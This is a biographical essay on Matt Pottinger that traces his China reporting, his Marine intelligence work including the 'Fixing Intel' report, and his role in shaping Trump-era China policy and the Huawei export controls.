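# Matt Pottinger: from China correspondent and Marine to deputy national security advisor

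## Reporting from China and the decision to join the Marines, 1998–2005

Matt Pottinger (born 1973) is an American former journalist and Marine officer who helped shape US policy toward China in the White House during Donald Trump's first term. He reported from China for Reuters from 1998 to 2001 and for the Wall Street Journal from 2001 to 2005, then joined the Marine Corps and served three combat deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2017 he became senior director for Asia on the National Security Council staff, and from September 2019 to January 2021 he was deputy national security advisor. He now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and argues for keeping advanced AI chips from China.

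The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. Formally, it is a committee chaired by the president, and its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state and defense. The name is also commonly used for the committee's staff, which the national security advisor leads. The State Department, the Pentagon and the Treasury may disagree on, say, an arms sale to Taiwan. The NSC staff collects their positions, convenes meetings and takes unresolved disputes to the president. Each senior director handles one region or subject. The deputy national security advisor ranks second on the staff and usually chairs the meetings where the departments' second-ranking officials try to settle a question before it goes to the cabinet. According to USCC's *Matt Pottinger Bio* (2021), on the site of a commission that advises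 Congress on China, Pottinger as deputy "coordinated the full spectrum of national security policy". The deputy commands no troops and runs no department, so the job's influence depends on access to the president and on how options are presented to the president.

Accounts of Pottinger's policy tend to start with his years as a reporter. *Matthew Pottinger faced Communist China's intimidation as a reporter*, a Washington Post profile (Nakashima, Nakamura and Leonnig, 2020), traces the administration's hard line partly to his distrust of the government he had once covered. It is harder than the profiles suggest to establish how much of that outlook he had formed by 2005.

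### The engagement view

When Pottinger started at Reuters, leaders of both US parties supported engagement, the policy of using trade and contact to draw China toward a liberal order. Supporters argued that foreign investors need enforceable contracts, that a richer middle class would want a say in government, and that a state that profited from the world trading system would have a reason to follow its rules.

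Pottinger found the evidence for this persuasive at the time. In *The hardliner*, a 2024 interview with Crabtree for the Mekong Review, he said he would have counted himself "as an optimist in the 1990s". The economy was liberalizing, and Chinese people had more freedom to travel and to marry whom they liked. Jon Finer, who later succeeded Pottinger as deputy national security advisor, arrived in Hong Kong as a journalist in 2001 and had a desk down the hallway from him. In *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026), prepared for a House committee, he recalled that Beijing had won the 2008 Olympics two months before he landed and that China entered the World Trade Organization (WTO) two months after.

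Finer, who served under a Democratic president, now calls many of that period's assumptions about China "wildly optimistic and just plain wrong". Pottinger later gave a harsher verdict, summarized in The Wire China's *Matthew Pottinger on Flipping the U.S.-China Paradigm on Its Head* (2022), that US leaders had deluded themselves into believing closer economic ties would change how Beijing governed. Both men were speaking with hindsight, and the expectation lasted well beyond Pottinger's time as a correspondent. The Wall Street Journal later reported that US officials came away from a 2012 visit by Xi Jinping, China's incoming leader, believing that he probably shared their interest in closer integration with the US-led order.

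### The work he published

Pottinger began studying Chinese at his Massachusetts high school, partly to get out of Spanish class. The school cancelled a summer exchange in Beijing after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and he bought his first newspaper subscription to follow the events. He earned a degree in Chinese studies at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he also read classical Chinese, and studied in Beijing and Taiwan before Reuters hired him. He told Ferriss (2024), in *A Strategic Deep Dive on TikTok, The Boiling Moat of Taiwan*, that while at the Journal he began corresponding with Bao Tong, a former senior party aide who had gone to prison for siding with the students in 1989.

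His biggest story was SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), which infected 8,098 people and killed 774. In the Journal of March 19, 2003, Margot Cohen, Peter Fritsch and Pottinger retraced the last working trip of Johnny Chen, a 49-year-old garment merchandiser who fell ill in Hanoi days after leaving Hong Kong. Health officials linked Chen to 63 confirmed and suspected cases in Vietnam, nearly a third of the known cases worldwide that week. Two weeks later Pottinger was working from home in Hong Kong on his editor's orders, he said in *SARS Update*, a Living on Earth radio interview.

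On May 2, Cohen, Gautam Naik and Pottinger published an account of the World Health Organization's (WHO) response. In Hanoi, WHO officials argued with a vice minister of health for four hours, and he sided with them over Vietnamese experts who thought the illness was ordinary influenza. Chinese officials kept a WHO team out of Guangdong, the southern province where the outbreak began, until early April. The health minister then announced that Beijing had only 12 cases. On April 16 the WHO team estimated that the city had 200 probable cases, compared with the official count of 37. Within days the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city raised its count nearly tenfold.

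That concealment is well documented. According to Nieman Reports' *Medical Reporting*, local journalists who pursued the story later revealed that a memo had ordered them to drop it. But Vietnam's government, which was also communist, comes out well in the May article, so one-party rule alone doesn't explain the difference. The Journal also reported some improvement in China when SARS returned in early 2004. The WHO commended Chinese officials for isolating the patients and tracing their contacts, but complained that data still arrived too slowly.

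Two other pieces show his range. In December 2004, Pottinger, Steve Stecklow and John J. Fialka wrote "A Hidden Cost of China's Growth: Mercury Migration", about pollution from China's boom reaching other countries' air and water. The following April, in "Henan Fights Back Against Years of Slurs, Jokes", he covered prejudice inside China against people from Henan, a populous central province, and their efforts to answer it. Neither subject suggests a writer preoccupied with the Communist Party's ambitions abroad. In PBS's *Matt Pottinger* (2024), he called the period "a great time to be a reporter in China".

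### Run-ins with the authorities

In a December 2005 essay explaining why he had left the Journal, Pottinger described how he had been treated while reporting on corruption. Government agents had videotaped him talking to a source. Police had arrested him, and he had flushed his notes down a toilet so they couldn't take them. A "government goon" had punched him in the face in a Beijing Starbucks to stop him from investigating a Chinese company's sale of nuclear fuel abroad.

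These are his own accounts, and the details vary a little between tellings. Newswatch's *Ex-WSJ reporter joins the Marines* (2006) summarizes an ABC News interview in which he was arrested for writing about corruption, and policemen stood around him at the toilet as he flushed his notebook page by page. The summary leaves unclear whether he was hiding the notes or destroying them under orders. The Starbucks story varies more. The political consultant Dick Morris gave a different version in *A young man & his ideals* (2005), two months before Pottinger's essay appeared. In that version, Pottinger was interviewing workers who were protesting official corruption, and the attacker punched him and told him to get out of the country. Both versions could be true if the workers had some connection to the fuel company, but neither mentions one.

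Pottinger described another detention in more detail in a 2011 lecture quoted by Quinn (2020) in National Review. He said he normally left sensitive villages before sundown, but once stayed too long while interviewing farmers about a local scandal. He was picked up in a black sedan and questioned for five hours. His interrogators warned him not to write about the scandal, but he wrote a front-page story for the Journal.

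There is little independent corroboration of Pottinger's stories. His school friend John Avlon repeated the claim of an attack in *Gen Xer Joins the U.S. Marines*, a December 2005 column in The New York Sun, but Avlon was in New York and evidently heard it from Pottinger. *Ex-Reuters reporter helps shape Trump hard line on China*, published on The Baron, a website for Reuters veterans, quotes Paul Eckert, who worked with Pottinger in China, as saying that many correspondents "tend to sour on China" because "the regime gets to you over time". His remark supports the general mood of the stories but doesn't confirm any specific incident. The stories are unconfirmed but believable, because Pottinger was telling them by 2005, long before he had a China policy to defend, and they are consistent with how Chinese police treated foreign reporters in those years.

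Pottinger told Crabtree that his run-ins usually involved corrupt local officials who could use the police for their own ends. Because local officials were to blame, a supporter of engagement could have seen these incidents as abuses that better courts and a stronger central government would eventually curb. Pottinger seems to have thought more about his sources. In a 2010 talk at his old school, reported by Milton Academy, he said that worrying about what happened to people who had spoken to him for a corruption story gave him the idea of serving his country.

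### "Mightier Than the Pen"

The Journal published the essay *Mightier Than the Pen* on December 15, 2005, the day before Pottinger, then 32, became a second lieutenant. Pottinger (2005) wrote that "it felt like the time had come to stop reporting events," but said this was only the short answer for why he joined the Marines.

Pottinger's longer explanation for joining the Marines starts with his seven years in China, where he saw a poor country turn into a world power and also saw "what a nondemocratic country can do to its citizens". He concluded that most of the world's governments behave this way and that the United States is the exception. He said living abroad had made him value the separation of powers, a free press and the vote, and had also made him more aware of what was wrong at home.

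All this explains a wish to protect the country but, as Pottinger himself points out, not why he chose the Marines. About a year earlier, at his sister's house, he had come across a video of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, beheading an American. He felt terror, then anger. He wrote that people often discuss how US policy radicalizes young men in the Middle East but seldom how those men's actions radicalize Americans, and that he himself "became their blowback."

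He did not think a moment of revulsion justified a change of career. But the next day, at a lunch at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, he met a Marine colonel just back from Iraq. The colonel described how Marines looked after one another, which struck Pottinger as a model for how the United States should behave in the world. When Pottinger half-joked that at 31 he was too old to serve, the colonel disagreed. A day later he spoke to a recruiting officer, who was unimpressed by his Chinese and asked about his endurance.

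After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the Journal sent Pottinger to Thailand, where he visited an air base from which a Marine was running the relief effort. He decided that war and disaster relief both consist mostly of preparation and logistics, and that no other country could have mounted the operation he was watching. Before leaving Thailand he tried to exercise, but he lost his breath after five minutes of running and managed only half a pull-up. A Marine studying in Beijing trained him. By April 2005 he could do 13 pull-ups and run three miles in just under 21 minutes, which was barely enough for the Marines.

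His later retellings emphasize different events. He began his 2024 account to Ferriss with September 11, 2001, when he was in New York to see his editors, whose offices were across the street from the World Trade Center. He had turned down his father's suggestion that they have breakfast at the top of one of the towers that morning. He also said that the war in Iraq was plainly going badly by 2004, and that he met the colonel around the time of the tsunami or after it. In the 2005 essay, he did not mention September 11 or judge how the war was going, but he included the beheading video, which he left out in 2024. Where the accounts conflict, the essay is the better guide to the order of events, since he wrote it within about a year of them. The omissions are harder to interpret. September 11 was certainly on his mind in 2005 even though the essay omits it, because Avlon's column, written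 the same month, gives it a large part in his decision.

### Doubts about convergence

In a September 2020 conversation hosted by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, Pottinger, then deputy national security advisor, said that by 2004 he had felt uneasy that China "was not really going to converge with the more liberal order". He said he had come to believe that once China was strong enough, it would influence the world "on the terms of the ruling party".

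Pottinger made no such forecast in the Journal essay, and he did not mention the WTO, reform, or what Americans had hoped China would become. He condemned how the Chinese government treated people and noted that it might soon own a trillion dollars of American debt. He also wrote that Americans should be free to reinvent their country "from within, not according to someone else's dictates". That phrase may allude to China, but he named no country, and the enemy in the essay is Zarqawi. His decision to join the Marines does not itself suggest a focus on China either. He told Morris that autumn that the Marines needed Arabic speakers more than Chinese speakers.

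The interview with Morris is better evidence for his recollection. In it, Pottinger said that economic growth and control of information kept the regime in power, and that it was good at both. Western companies were selling Beijing the equipment and software for its internet censorship, so at least some trade was strengthening the controls that engagement was meant to loosen. He expected the party to blame the United States and Japan if a recession came. He took the argument further in May 2007 in a Washington Post op-ed, "A Trust Murdoch Won't Keep", which he wrote from Iraq to oppose Rupert Murdoch's bid for the Journal. He recalled that Murdoch had dropped the BBC from his Asian satellite service after Beijing complained about its coverage. Murdoch said the reasons were commercial. Pottinger was defending his old newspaper and had good reason to pick damaging examples, but in the pattern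 he described, doing business with China changed the Western company, when engagement was supposed to change China.

Pottinger was skeptical by 2005, and "unease" is a fair word for it. The only evidence that he had firmly concluded by then that convergence had failed is his own memory, which is not entirely consistent. He told Crabtree that there was no single turning point, and that through 2005 the reforms that preceded WTO entry had seemed to be stalling. But when Crabtree asked when his views on China began to change, he talked about trips he made after leaving active duty, when he found the country more corrupt and less hopeful. Before those trips, as a Marine in Okinawa preparing for a combat deployment, he had read *The China Fantasy*, a 2007 book in which the journalist James Mann argued that China would not liberalize as Americans hoped.

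## Marine intelligence service and the "Fixing Intel" report

Pottinger received his commission in December 2005, after a ten-week officer candidate course that 40 percent of his class did not finish. He said in *Meet Captain Matt Pottinger, United States Marine Corps* (2011), a profile on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the course had taught him "to be very, very humble". After infantry training he specialized in intelligence.

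Pottinger deployed three times. He served in Iraq from April to November 2007, during the US troop surge, as an intelligence officer with an infantry battalion. Mike Gallagher, who later chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was on the same deployment. Pottinger then served in Afghanistan from November 2008 to May 2009 and again from July 2009 to May 2010. The Marine Corps named him its intelligence officer of the year for 2009, and his decorations include the Bronze Star. Little about his work in Iraq is public, but he wrote about his Afghan tours while he was still there.

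### Female engagement teams

Counterinsurgency means fighting a rebel movement mainly by protecting the population and winning its support. In Afghanistan's Pashtun countryside, where the Taliban was strongest, custom kept male soldiers from talking to women. After more than seven years in the country, US forces had hardly spoken to half of its adults. In February 2009 Pottinger helped organize and train a handful of women Marines and a civilian linguist to visit village women at home. The Marines called the group a female engagement team.

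Its first mission was in Farah province, as part of an operation to surround and search an area. Burton (2009) reports in *A few good women* that the women wore brightly colored scarves so villagers could see they were women. Their leader, Second Lieutenant Johanna Shaffer, said that families showed them around their homes and shared their opinions of the Marines. The infantry captain they supported said the village men had not objected. Burton was a corporal writing for the Marines' own news service, so this is an early account from inside the Marines.

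Accounts usually describe Pottinger as a co-founder, and others share the credit. Hali Jilani, a Pashtun-American adviser to the Marines, told the Marine Corps Association that she had urged General Larry Nicholson in Fallujah to make use of the women under his command. The Marines had also used women in Iraq to search other women.

A year after the first mission, Pottinger, Jilani and Claire Russo, a former Marine officer advising the Army, published *Trying to Win Afghanistan without Afghan Women* (2010), a complaint about how little had come of it. They reported that women who had feared foreign troops lost some of that fear after talking to the team. But they argued that commanders assumed such talks would achieve nothing and would offend Pashtun men. Commanders also left the teams out of planning and would not release women from their regular jobs to do the work properly. The three wrote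 that in 2009 a US servicewoman in Afghanistan was statistically more likely to get pregnant than to meet an Afghan woman off base.

They also described the teams' mistakes. One team searched women at the door of a health center in full view of men. Patients then stayed away, and the doctors asked the team not to come back. Pottinger and his co-authors concluded that a badly trained team was no better than none, and that a single pass through a village tended to cause more friction than goodwill.

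The command had already ordered all units to form teams in November 2009, and in March 2010 the Marines trained 40 women in California for the first full-time teams. Reports from the field were discouraging. For The Nation's *Woman to Woman in Afghanistan*, a reporter who opposed the war joined an Army team in Kunar province that summer. The village women spent most of a meeting berating the Americans because an earlier team had promised them seeds and never returned. When the women said they were afraid of Taliban reprisals, the team leader changed the subject, and the team's mission report described the area as safe.

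Azarbaijani-Moghaddam (2014) studied the female engagement teams at greater length in *Seeking out their Afghan sisters*, a working paper for a Norwegian research institute. According to a summary of its findings reposted by Jones (2015) in *The Failure of Female Engagement Teams in Afghanistan*, the teams were largely ineffective, and Afghans with three decades' experience of foreign aid projects manipulated them easily. The Marines picked up some cultural information but had no way to measure the teams' effect on the wider mission. Pottinger and his co-authors had predicted some of this failure when they warned against untrained teams and single visits. Better training would have done less to prevent the manipulation, because the villagers had seen many well-meaning outsiders come and go and knew what to ask them for.

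### The argument of "Fixing Intel"

In 2009, Pottinger was in Okinawa between his two Afghan tours. According to CNAS, his reports from the first tour caught the attention of senior commanders, who recruited him to Major General Michael Flynn's staff in Kabul. Flynn was the chief intelligence officer for the International Security Assistance Force, the 44-nation coalition in Afghanistan. Its new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, had arrived that June with orders to put the population first. Pottinger, a captain, became one of Flynn's advisers.

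On January 4, 2010, CNAS published *Fixing Intel*, a 26-page paper by Flynn, Pottinger and Paul Batchelor, a senior civilian from the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Fixing Intel* said that after eight years of war, US intelligence was "only marginally relevant to the overall strategy" and had studied the insurgents while neglecting everyone else. Officers could chart a bomb-making network but could not say who owned the land in a district, which local figures mattered, or whether aid projects had made villagers more cooperative.

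"Fixing Intel" traced the problem through the chain of command. Intelligence officers in battalions, the units of several hundred troops who patrolled the districts, knew a great deal about their areas from minutes of meetings with elders, patrol notes and surveys of local opinion, but had too few people to write it all up. The brigades and regional headquarters above them had plenty of analysts but little firsthand information. Because roadside bombs were killing soldiers, those headquarters used analysts and drones to find the bombers, then sent down reports about an enemy the battalions already knew. Some battalion officers said they learned more useful information from American newspapers than from the regional summaries. Analysts in Kabul and Washington had so little information that many compared their work to fortune-telling.

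This arrangement makes sense in a conventional war, because satellites and spy planes can show a unit what lies ahead. "Fixing Intel" argued that in a guerrilla war the soldier or aid worker on the spot usually knows most, so information has to travel upward. It also argued that killing insurgents tends to create more of them, because relatives seek revenge. Soviet forces killed hundreds of thousands of Afghans in the 1980s and faced a larger insurgency near the end of the war than at the start.

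"Fixing Intel" proposed that some analysts work like reporters. They would leave their offices and travel between battalions, reconstruction teams and willing aid groups, collecting what those people had already written. Each analyst would cover everything in a few districts instead of one subject, such as drug trafficking, across a whole province. The report compared this to a sports desk, where an editor assigns one reporter to each football team instead of having one cover every punter in the league. The analysts would write a full description of each important district and ideally update it every six weeks.

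They would hand their material to "information brokers" at new offices called Stability Operations Information Centers. The brokers would file everything, keep its classification as low as possible and get reports to whoever needed them, on compact discs if the networks did not connect. In the south and east, where most of the troops were, State Department civilians would run the centers. The existing intelligence centers worked in sealed rooms that an Afghan aid worker could not enter, and they helped plan raids and airstrikes, which some civilians would not want to be associated with. "Fixing Intel" still favored keeping those older centers. One in Iraq had made possible the strike that killed Zarqawi, whose beheading video had helped persuade Pottinger to enlist.

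"Fixing Intel" used the story of a village well to argue for sharing information. Foreigners had paid for the well, and the village's women destroyed it because the long walk to the river had been their only chance to meet. The story came from a classified report by one of the older centers, which shows that those centers sometimes paid attention to the population. But secrecy, the paper argued, kept such information from the next group planning a well.

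Flynn was the senior author, and "Fixing Intel" told readers to treat its contents as his directive. Nobody has published an account of who drafted what, but much of the paper reads like the work of a former correspondent. It calls for analysts to work like reporters and to write narratives instead of PowerPoint slides, and a footnote suggests that the government hire newspaper journalists who had lost their jobs. In the CNAS profile, Pottinger said that experienced print reporters who spent time in the field often gave senior officers a more coherent picture than the data that came up through the bureaucracy. He was probably the source of the paper's journalistic model, though McChrystal and his deputy had already ordered intelligence staffs to study the population.

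### The example of Nawa

The fullest example of a unit "getting it right" was the 1st Battalion, 5th Marines, in Nawa, a farming district of 70,000 people in Helmand province. In June 2009, the small force of Marines and British soldiers there could not go a kilometer from its base without coming under fire, and farmers would not look at the troops. Eight hundred Marines landed by helicopter on July 2 and set up nearly two dozen patrol bases across the district.

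Early on, the battalion's intelligence officer and his deputy sent their analysts out to the infantry companies instead of keeping them at headquarters, and made understanding the residents a priority. Companies that were short of analysts assigned riflemen to the job full-time. Because there was no data network, the deputy held a nightly radio call in which each analyst read out what he had learned that day. The deputy typed up a single report and sent the companies new questions. He asked at first about roads, wells and markets, and later about who was quarreling with whom and whether people felt safer with the Marines nearby.

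The answers showed that village elders resented the Taliban for giving their authority to young fighters and mullahs, but were afraid to object. The battalion commander began traveling with the district governor to meet residents, and the Marines paid for projects that addressed complaints from the surveys. The governor then persuaded the elders to revive their traditional council. After five months the market was busy again, and incidents involving roadside bombs had fallen by 90 percent.

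Flynn and colleagues admitted that Nawa had been lucky in its governor and that the number of troops was vital. The district had about 1,400 Marines, Afghan soldiers and police, or one for every 50 residents. But they called the intelligence work "equally decisive". As evidence, they cited a brigade in the east that had assigned a large team solely to the bomb networks. Bombings there rose by 20 percent, while those in neighboring areas more than doubled. They conceded that the comparison was anecdotal.

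John Burnham, commenting under Small Wars Journal's *Changes to Intelligence Mission in Afghanistan Urged* (2010), thought "Fixing Intel" had confused correlation with causation. He wrote that the Marines had fought hard and taken casualties before Nawa grew quiet, which the paper mentioned only in a phrase. He argued that the intelligence officer of the small force pinned down in June could not have done the same work just by thinking differently, and the paper contains nothing to refute this. The paper also compares midsummer with early winter, when fighting in Afghanistan usually slackens. The Nawa example shows how a battalion can collect and use information about a population, but not how much of the calm came from that information and how much from the 800 Marines.

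### Reception

The Pentagon learned of the paper at the same time as the public. On January 6 its press secretary, Geoff Morrell, called it the kind of "candid, critical self-assessment" that Defense Secretary Robert Gates valued, though Gates had not yet read it (Kruzel, 2010, *Report criticizes intelligence gathering practices in Afghanistan*). After Gates read it, Morrell said the secretary found the analysis "brilliant" and the findings "spot on", but had "real reservations" about a private group publishing it. Another official told VOA that this way of publishing was "irregular" and "a bit peculiar" (*Gates Endorses Critique of Military Intelligence in Afghanistan*).

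Flynn explained, in remarks quoted in Ploughshares Fund's *How a Plugged-In DC Think Tank Published a General’s Brutal Intel Critique*, that he wanted to get the report out fast, reach as many people as possible and start an argument. Many intelligence officers resented the report's description of their work as disengaged and marginal, according to *Intel report rattles the ranks but gets backing from Gates*, a 2010 article in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes.

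Some intelligence staffs had a reasonable defense, because they answer the questions that commanders set, and for years commanders had asked about the enemy. One commenter at Small Wars Journal accused Flynn of blaming analysts because they could not hit back. "Fixing Intel" had partly anticipated this criticism. It quoted Marine doctrine that intelligence failures are failures of command, and told commanders to write better questions.

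In *Looking for Intel? . . . or Looking for Answers?*, Blanken and Overbaugh (2012) doubted that the plan could work as designed. The plan widened the job of military intelligence while cutting through much of its hierarchy, and they thought the services lacked the people to carry it out.

In his Small Wars Journal comment, Burnham also complained that the paper ignored how the war's aims had grown from a punitive expedition to building a state, without the troops or the strategy to match. McChrystal had said that persuading the population would win the conflict, so Flynn and his co-authors could have replied that the goal was clear enough by then, but the White House had only just settled the question. Morrell linked the paper to a months-long debate, which ended in December 2009, over how far to pursue counterinsurgency and how far simply to hunt terrorists. President Obama chose to send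 30,000 more troops, and still described his central aim as defeating al-Qaeda and the Taliban. For most of the eight years that the paper condemned, intelligence officers had no settled strategy for their work to be relevant to. Burnham's argument is stronger on this point, though it doesn't excuse headquarters for sending battalions reports on what the battalions had told them.

### What the centers achieved

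The military did build the information centers. Katz (2013), in *Fitting Intelligence to the Fight*, describes how Flynn and his successor placed them in a larger program alongside other units that gathered social and cultural information. It is hard to establish whether the centers helped. The Defense Department's inspector general investigated whether they gave commanders a useful picture of Afghan politics, economics and culture, and whether to keep them for future wars. The resulting report, DoD Inspector General's *Review of Stability Operations Information Centers in Afghanistan* (2012), is for official use only. A public summary of a few lines in DoD Inspector General's *DoD IG Update* (2012) states that the centers were providing the kinds of information needed and that the military should change its doctrine to preserve the lessons.

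That assessment of the centers' output is favorable, but it contains no evidence that the centers improved commanders' decisions or made any district safer. The evidence on results is thin and comes largely from skeptics. Katz summarizes a 2012 study for the RAND Corporation in which Ben Connable found that intelligence staffs were still failing to explain the war to commanders. Connable objected in particular to sorting people by color, with red for the enemy and white for the population, because an Afghan could have several loyalties at once. *Fixing Intel* had used the same colors, even as it asked for more attention to the population.

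Katz thought the centers were "a step in the right direction" but could accomplish only so much. He argued that more information makes someone planning a bombing raid more confident, but does the same for someone trying to reshape a society only up to a point, because a planner who learns enough about a valley begins to see how many ways a project there could go wrong. Every researcher he knew of with decades of experience in Afghanistan dismissed the effectiveness of such projects. If he is right, good district reports would have been most valuable as evidence against the strategy they were meant to support. Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor did not raise that possibility, and assumed that the campaign could succeed if its leaders understood the country better.

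### New York, 2010–2016

Pottinger left active duty in 2010 and remained in the reserve. He spent 2010–2011 in New York as the Edward R. Murrow Press Fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a fellowship for returning foreign correspondents. In talks that year, he worried about the distance between Americans who served and those they protected. He told pupils at Milton Academy that Princeton had sent hundreds of students into the military in the late 1950s, but had only about ten graduates planning to join at the time of his talk. He argued that civilian leaders needed to understand what armed force can and cannot do, and that this understanding comes with experience. CNAS reported that some people in the Pentagon found him too outspoken.

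He then founded and led a consultancy that advised on risk in Asia, and later ran Asia research at a New York investment fund. He published little under his own name in these years, so there is hardly any contemporary record of how his view of Beijing was changing. He kept his connection with Flynn after Kabul, and it brought him to the White House in 2017.

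## In the White House, 2017–2021: China policy, the pandemic and resignation

After the November 2016 election, Flynn, whom Trump had chosen as national security advisor, invited Pottinger to brief the incoming team. Flynn's incoming deputy, K.T. McFarland, was also a friend of Pottinger's. Pottinger wrote the team a 12-page paper on what he thought China policy should be, which led to a job offer as senior director for Asia. He told Bob Davis, who interviewed him for The Wire China, that he didn't know what to expect from Trump but that mentors strongly urged him to accept.

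Flynn resigned after 24 days, over his contacts with the Russian ambassador. Pottinger stayed on under H.R. McMaster, an Army general, and then under John Bolton, who replaced McMaster in April 2018. Davis calls him "a skilled bureaucratic operator". It must also have helped that McMaster and Bolton both wanted a harder line on Beijing, though they agreed on little else. Bolton left in September 2019. His successor, Robert O'Brien, had been the government's envoy for hostages. In *Matthew Pottinger*, Cerny (2019) writes that O'Brien took a zero-sum view of international affairs but lacked Bolton's extreme positions. O'Brien made Pottinger his deputy within days.

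### The case for strategic competition

Pottinger told Davis that a quarter-century of engagement with China had failed. He cited speeches by Bill Clinton and by senior officials under George W. Bush to show that the policy had aimed to change China's politics as well as its economy. In his view, the Communist Party spent those years working to undermine American power, first inside China, then in Asia and then worldwide, while Washington acted as if it were "blind and deaf".

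Pottinger reasoned that if the party's aims were fixed, more contact would not change them, and the United States would later have to counter strength that its own concessions had helped build. So he wanted to put pressure on Beijing through tariffs, limits on technology sales and action against espionage. He also objected to how earlier administrations had negotiated with hostile governments. Mid-level officials would talk for years and obtain a promise, Washington would ease the economic pressure, and the other government would break its word. Pottinger preferred a friendly channel between leaders while the pressure kept rising. His main example was North Korea. The UN Security Council tightened sanctions four times in 2017, with China's support, and Trump then met Kim Jong Un without lifting them. But North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. The example shows that a government can hold talks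 while keeping up pressure, but it is little evidence of whether doing so works.

He was more persuasive on reciprocity. China let foreign companies have only a small share of its telecoms equipment market, while its national champion, Huawei, sold abroad with state financing. On this view, China had started to separate the two economies, and Washington was "merely catching up".

### The case for a deal and for engagement

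Several of Trump's economic officials, led by Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, wanted to use tariffs to get a trade agreement and then ease off. They worried about markets, farmers and companies that depended on Chinese customers. They also argued that China would have less reason to compromise if it expected Washington to keep punishing it regardless.

Trump often sided with them. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. The ban nearly shut ZTE down, and Trump had it lifted after Xi asked him to. At a summit in Osaka in June 2019, he said American companies could keep selling to Huawei, weeks after his administration had restricted those sales.

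Human rights caused a sharper dispute. Bolton, citing the American interpreter, wrote in his 2020 memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, that Trump told Xi in Osaka to go ahead with the camps in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale. Bolton also wrote that Pottinger had told him of a similar remark by Trump in China in 2017. Trump denied the Osaka exchange. When Davis raised it, Pottinger said he didn't recall Trump talking about Xinjiang "in a group meeting with Xi". That doesn't settle the matter, because in Bolton's account only interpreters were with the two leaders. Pottinger pointed instead to Trump's actions, saying that Trump approved sanctions and import bans over Xinjiang when no other Western leader had. He conceded that the president's rhetoric "often left much to be desired".

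The officials who wanted a deal got one in January 2020. In the "Phase One" agreement, China promised to buy $200 billion of American goods and services above 2017 levels over two years. It bought none of that additional amount. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but the result fits Pottinger's complaint about promises better than Mnuchin's hopes.

Outside the government, about a hundred scholars and former officials signed an open letter in The Washington Post in July 2019 under the headline "China is not an enemy". They agreed that Beijing's conduct at home and abroad had become troubling, but argued that treating China as an enemy would weaken Chinese officials who favored moderation and alienate American allies, who did not want to choose sides. The same year, in "The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China", the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued that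 critics were faulting engagement for missing a goal it had never really had. He wrote that US governments had mainly wanted to bring China into international institutions and keep relations stable, and that few officials had promised democracy. The record contains evidence for both sides. Clinton predicted in 2000 that joining the World Trade Organization would advance political freedom in China, but he also made a commercial case that didn't depend on it.

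Evan Feigenbaum, a former State Department official, accepted that the United States and China were competing but doubted that the administration was competing well. He wrote that Washington had to "outperform the Chinese competition, not just belittle it".

### The strategy documents

The first public sign of the new policy was the National Security Strategy of December 2017, a statement of aims that presidents send to Congress. It noted that US policy had for decades rested on the belief that supporting China's rise would liberalize the country, but that China had instead expanded its power "at the expense of the sovereignty of others". Axios' *Trump's new China strategy appears more contentious* (2018) quoted this passage as evidence that the government had declared engagement a failure.

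A secret companion document, the National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Framework for the Indo-Pacific* (2021), is closer to Pottinger's own work. O'Brien wrote in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* that Trump's White House approved it in February 2018 to carry out the public strategy in Asia, and that it guided policy for three years. O'Brien declassified the ten pages on January 5, 2021, and the White House published them a week later, more than two decades ahead of schedule. The first page lists "MPottinger" as the official who classified the document. That doesn't prove he wrote it, though the Washington Examiner's *Declassified Trump strategy aimed to challenge China, strengthen India, and defend Taiwan* concluded that he appeared to have done so. Pottinger told Davis that his transition paper became the basis for the framework "in many respects".

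The framework assumes that competition with China will persist because the two countries' political and economic systems differ in "nature and goals". If that is right, no trade agreement can end the rivalry. The framework also assumes that China wants to dominate technologies such as artificial intelligence and use them "in the service of authoritarianism", and that it will press harder for unification with Taiwan.

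From there they set out aims for each part of the region:

- India would become a counterweight to China, with American diplomatic, military and intelligence support.
- The United States, Japan, Australia and India would form the hubs of a security grouping.
- US forces would be able to deny China lasting control of the air and sea inside the "first island chain", the line of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, and would defend the islands on it.
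- Washington would tighten its screening of Chinese investment and work with allies to stop China acquiring strategic technology.

The plan also allowed for cooperation with China "when beneficial to U.S. interests", through fewer and more senior meetings.

Axios' *Newly declassified report lays out U.S. strategy in Asia* (2021) found that the administration had kept close to several of these aims. The administration had more trouble with trade and alliances. The drafters wanted trade agreements that would make Asia less dependent on China, but Trump had pulled out of the largest one, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in his first week. They also wanted American alliances to be more credible, but Trump publicly questioned whether allies were worth defending. Pottinger described the contrast between the president's words and his government's actions as "a kind of good-cop, bad-cop routine", but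 allies could not easily tell whether it was a routine or a real disagreement.

### The Huawei measures

Pottinger spent much of his time trying to keep Huawei, the largest maker of mobile network equipment, out of other countries' 5G systems. He argued that allies could not trust a supplier answerable to the Chinese state with their communications, and that Huawei's low prices came from subsidies and decades of stolen technology. Huawei denied that it spied for Beijing or would do so. Months of American lobbying had limited success in Britain, which decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks.

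Washington then tightened its restrictions on Huawei's supplies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department had put the company on its Entity List, so American firms needed a license to sell to it. Huawei could still design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan. A year later the department closed that route with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad if the maker uses American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. In August 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips designed by other companies, to keep Huawei from buying substitutes.

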